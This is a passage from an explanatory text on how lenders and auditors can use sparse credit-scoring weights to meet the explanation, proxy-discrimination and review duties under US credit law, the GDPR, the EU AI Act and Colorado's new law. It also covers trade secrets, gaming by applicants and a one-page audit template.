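Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down a completed application normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the reasons must come from attributes that the lender actually scored.

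In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. On this point US law requires reports that are true to the model. A suppressor that took many points off an applicant's score therefore belongs in the letter, although it has no relation of its own to default.

With a sparse classifier, the lender can rank the reasons for its decision by how many points the applicant lost on each attribute relative to a stated reference. But Regulation B does not require the lender's letter to explain why an attribute counted against the applicant, how far the score fell short, or whether an improvement would be enough.

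The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on applying these duties to newer models. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to pick the nearest item on a sample form if that item misdescribed the real reason. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

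Regulation B also allows a statistically sound credit score to use age, provided it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. An auditor can check this from a signed list of weights but not from an unsigned measure of relevance.

### Rent and employment records as proxies

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies and lead to unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The weights show whether a score uses such records, but not which groups tend to have good ones.

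An auditor who knows or can estimate which group each applicant belongs to can combine that information with the weights. The gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum, over all attributes, of

weight × (average in group 1 − average in group 2)

In this invented scorecard, more points mean a lower risk.

| Attribute | Points | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
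| No missed loan payments | 50 | 80% | 78% | 1 |
| A year of on-time rent on record | 30 | 70% | 40% | 9 |
| Two years in the same job | 20 | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Total | | | | 12 |

The rent record accounts for three quarters of the gap, although missed loan payments carry more points. To judge whether using the rent record is unfair, the auditor also has to check whether people without one default more often in both groups, and how much accuracy the score would lose without the rent record.

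Part of the reason for a decision may be how the data was collected. A tenant who pays in cash may have paid on time for years without leaving a record, so "no rent record" covers both unreliable tenants and reliable ones whose landlords reported nothing. PYMNTS notes that a lender must also identify any outside company whose report contributed to a refusal, and an entry such as "rent record, 30 points" does not name that company.

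The legal consequences of using a proxy changed on 21 July 2026, when a CFPB rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B took effect. Disparate impact is liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state disparate impact laws unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). So a mortgage lender, for example, still has a legal reason to calculate the gap. Deliberately choosing an attribute as a stand-in for race is still intentional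 discrimination.

*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, are questioning banks about their use of AI. With a readable score, a bank can answer only some of these questions. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024) traces possible discrimination by automated systems to their data, their opacity, and how people design and use them, and publishing the weights addresses the opacity.

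### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit standing.

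"Equal weighting" would have explained little even if it had been true. Suppose a score gives a weight of 0.05 per year to both age and time at the current address. Age, ranging from 18 to 90, can move the score by 3.6, while time at the address, ranging from 0 to 10 years, can move it by only 0.5. The phrase also leaves out the signs of the weights and the decision threshold.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the minimum that the agency should disclose:

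- the personal data behind each factor
- the formula
- the value the customer received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For a point score, the four items amount to the printed card and one person's entries.

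In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The Court did not adopt the list above as a minimum. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency disclosed, it must also explain the difference.

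A lender that sends an applicant only the points card would be taking a risk, even though the card is a simple formula. A safer letter would list the applicant's entries and points, the total, the threshold, and a flip set (the smallest set of changes that would have reversed the decision). The lender can get most of this information from the weights.

A sparse classifier's weights can show which changes would improve an applicant's score, but not whether those changes would help the applicant repay. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a bank's explanation recommends a higher salary. Following that advice could improve the score without lowering the chance of default. The bank's letter to the applicant should therefore say "would have changed our decision" rather than "would make you a safer borrower".

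The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Under Article 86, people can ask those organisations to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right also covers decisions in which a human has the final say, so an explanation may need to include how much a loan officer relied on the score, which can't be read from the weights.

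Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions this agreement as one of the influences on Colorado's legislators. The European Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring. Its proposal would postpone both Article 13 and the definition of a high-risk system. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it has little to apply to until that definition takes effect.

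The Act may also not cover very simple scores. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and excludes rules written entirely by people. That would probably exclude CHADS₂, the stroke score drawn up by a panel of experts. A score that an algorithm fitted to data is less clear, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines put some uses of logistic regression outside the definition. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

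### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments and focuses on people who receive an "adverse outcome", which the statute defines to include decisions that deny, end or materially reduce someone's access or eligibility (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*).

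Using a simple model does not exempt a company. According to the National Law Review, the law does not use the term "artificial intelligence" and covers any technology that processes personal data and computes outputs such as predictions. A five-attribute score in a bank's software fits this description. The duties apply when the output materially influences an important decision.

Under Colorado's amended AI law, a company must explain an adverse decision in plain language, within 30 days according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct inaccuracies. Sparsity helps because a customer can check five entries more easily than 130. But an entry such as "percentage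 of credit used" combines balances and limits from several lenders, and the customer needs those figures to find a mistake.

Customers can also ask for human review in some cases. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the reviewer as someone who knows the system's inputs, its limits and the principal factors in the decision. A points card makes the principal factors easy to learn. The experiments on displayed weights suggest that the reviewer also needs the rest of the applicant's record to notice a fact that the score ignores. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that define when a company can decline a review and bring loan servicing and debt collection within the law, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

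Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. The privacy organisation EPIC criticises this in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* and adds that many likely users of such technology are exempt. However, the new version removes exemptions that the old one gave to some federally regulated companies (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight, the law voids contract clauses that protect a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology. A bank that buys its score from a vendor should ask for the weights before signing.

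The table sets out what the weights contribute under each law.

| Duty | What the weights supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law: principal reasons | Points lost on each attribute | The reference used for ranking, and the company that supplied each record |
| GDPR: logic of an automated decision | Which data counted, and what would have changed the result | The threshold, the source of the data, and whether a change would help the applicant repay |
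| AI Act: role of the system and main elements of the decision | How the system produced the score | Who chose the threshold, and how staff used the score |
| Colorado: explanation, correction and review | A short list of data to show the customer | The records behind each entry, and relevant facts outside the score |

None of these explanations would normally reveal a proxy to the applicant, because that requires comparing groups of people.

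The lender should justify the threshold separately because it reflects how the lender weighs one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a lender earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,500 on one that defaults. Lending is then profitable on average as long as the risk of default is below 500/(500 + 4,500), or 10%. If the lender refuses everyone above 5%, it turns away customers who would be profitable on average. An auditor couldn't tell this from the weights and should ask the lender for its reasons.

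### Trade secrets

Companies object that their weights are trade secrets. Competitors could copy a published scorecard without paying for the data and the work behind it. Austria generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The Court of Justice rejected such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. The regulator or judge can check the formula itself even if the applicant receives only a summary. This seems a reasonable compromise for a large commercial scorecard, but the applicant has to trust someone else's check.

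Secrecy also does little to protect a very sparse score. Suppose the points on the mammography card were secret, but a program displayed the risk for any patient. Someone could enter a patient with none of the five attributes, then five more who each have a different attribute. Converting the six risks to log-odds and subtracting the first from each of the others gives the relative size of every weight. If the program displayed only "malignant" or "benign", anyone could still record its answers for all 18 combinations of shape, margin and age that the card allows.

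A lender's letters reveal information in the same way. If each one lists the points lost, a competitor could reconstruct much of the card by collecting letters from enough applicants. To keep the card secret, the lender would have to give applicants less information than they need. The lender's history of repaid and unpaid loans is harder to copy, because the lender can keep it private and still use it to refit the score.

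### Gaming

A second objection to publishing the weights is that applicants will change whichever attributes affect their scores. This can benefit both applicants and lenders, for example if people pay down debts and then default less often. A change is gaming if it improves the score without improving the outcome, such as moving a card balance elsewhere just before the lender checks it.

An invented example shows how publishing a classifier's weights can make an attribute less predictive. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a low card balance is on record for 60% of those who repay and 20% of those who default. After the lender publishes its weights, half of the borrowers without a low balance arrange to show one, but nobody's ability to repay changes.

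| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Low balance among borrowers who repay | 60% | 80% |
| Low balance among borrowers who default | 20% | 60% |
| Default rate of people with a low balance | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Weight that fits the data, in log-odds of repaying | 1.79 | 0.98 |

The published weight is now almost twice as large as it should be. The objection is therefore sound for attributes that people can change easily without affecting repayment. It is much weaker for age, or for five years of payments that another company has verified.

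Keeping the weights secret is only a partial remedy. Brokers and repeat borrowers can learn by trial and error what a lender rewards, so secrecy mainly disadvantages people who apply once without advice. A better defence is to choose attributes that are hard to fake, such as the average balance over a year instead of last month's balance. The lender should also monitor each attribute, since the spread of low balances and the rising default rate in the table would be visible in its records. If gaming makes an attribute less useful, the lender can refit the score.

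Publishing a lender's fraud checks would mainly help people who intend to deceive it. The lender can publish the weights of its credit score and keep the fraud checks confidential, but it still owes a specific reason to an applicant it refuses because of a fraud check.

### A one-page report

The template below covers what an auditor would need to start work, filled in for the mammography score from Liu and colleagues. "Clinic" marks information that the organisation using the score must supply.

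| Item | Entry for the mammography score |
|---|---|
| Output | Risk that a breast lesion is malignant |
| Points | Oval shape −2, irregular shape +4, circumscribed margin −5, spiculated margin +2, age 60 or over +3, any other shape or margin 0 |
| Conversion to risk | Log-odds = (total − 2)/3.3. The printed card understates the risk for totals above 5 |
| Threshold | Clinic, with reasons. A threshold of 60% means 4 points or more, and would treat a missed cancer as only two thirds as serious as a false alarm. At 10%, every total except −7 counts as malignant |
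| Data | 961 lesions from biopsy patients, 445 of them malignant, recorded at a German university hospital between 2003 and 2006. Clinic: how its own patients differ |
| Source of each attribute | Age from the patient's record, shape and margin from a radiologist's judgement. Clinic: how often two radiologists disagree |
| Accuracy on new patients | AUC of 0.853, with a margin of error of about ±0.06 if the test set was a fifth of the data. Clinic: results on its own patients |
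| Replaceable attributes | A threshold at age 45 can replace oval shape, with an AUC of 0.859. Clinic: how often each attribute appears in fits to half the cases |
| Relation to the outcome | Clinic: each attribute's own correlation with malignancy, beside its weight |
| Groups and proxies | The score uses age openly. Clinic: missed cancers and false alarms by age and ethnic group |
| Explaining one patient | Points compared with a patient who has none of the five attributes, plus the smallest change that would flip the classification |
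| Meaning of a change | Correcting a wrong entry corrects the estimated risk. No change to an entry alters the tumour |
| Known misuse | Ticking both "circumscribed" and "spiculated" for one margin |
| Version and contact | Clinic: dates of use, and the person who can answer questions |

The 10% threshold is right if missing a cancer is nine times as serious as an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, the score would spare only patients under 60 with an oval, circumscribed lesion from biopsy. A clinic that weighs the two mistakes this way might conclude that the score adds little to what it already does, even though the AUC looks good.

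A lender would add the name of the company that supplied each outside record, the reference it uses to rank reasons, and a table of points lost by group. It should also keep every old version of the page, because after a refit nobody can check last year's refusals against this year's weights. According to Holland & Knight, Colorado requires companies to keep their records for three years.
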